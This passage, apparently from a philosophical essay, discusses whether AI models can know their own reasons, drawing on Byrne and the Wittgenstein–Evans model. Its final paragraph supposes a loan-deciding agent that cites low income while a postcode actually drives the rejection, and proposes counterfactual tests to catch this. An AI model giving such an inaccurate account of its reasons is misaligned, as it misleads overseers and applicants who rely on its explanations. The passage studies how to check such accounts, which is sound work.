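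The transparency method could still work for a model, because it doesn't require a dedicated ability to inspect internal states. Singh and colleagues say they are criticizing the idea that models have such an ability, and they mention Byrne's account as a different view of self-knowledge. A model could give its reasons accurately by considering the question it was asked about, as people do on the Wittgenstein–Evans model. It wouldn't matter if another model could work them out equally well, just as Jeanne can know her reason even if her brother knows it too.

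Privileged access wouldn't be enough either. A model might reliably detect that someone had altered its internal activity and still give the wrong reason for choosing a flat. It can give the right reason only if what it judges to be a good reason guides its choice. Comparing a model's account of its own behaviour with an outsider's is still useful. If the model's account predicts that behaviour no better than a description of AI agents in general, the account probably doesn't depend on anything particular to that model.

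Suppose a bank uses an artificial agent to decide on loans, and the agent rejects an application, saying that the applicant's income is too low. The bank can run the application again with a higher income, and then with the original income and a different postcode. If only the new postcode changes the decision, the agent has given the wrong reason, even if a low income would have been a good one. If neither change makes a difference, the bank should try both together, since the income and the postcode might each have been enough for a rejection. The bank should treat the agent's stated reason as a hypothesis, although Wittgenstein thought that a person who states her reason isn't offering one.
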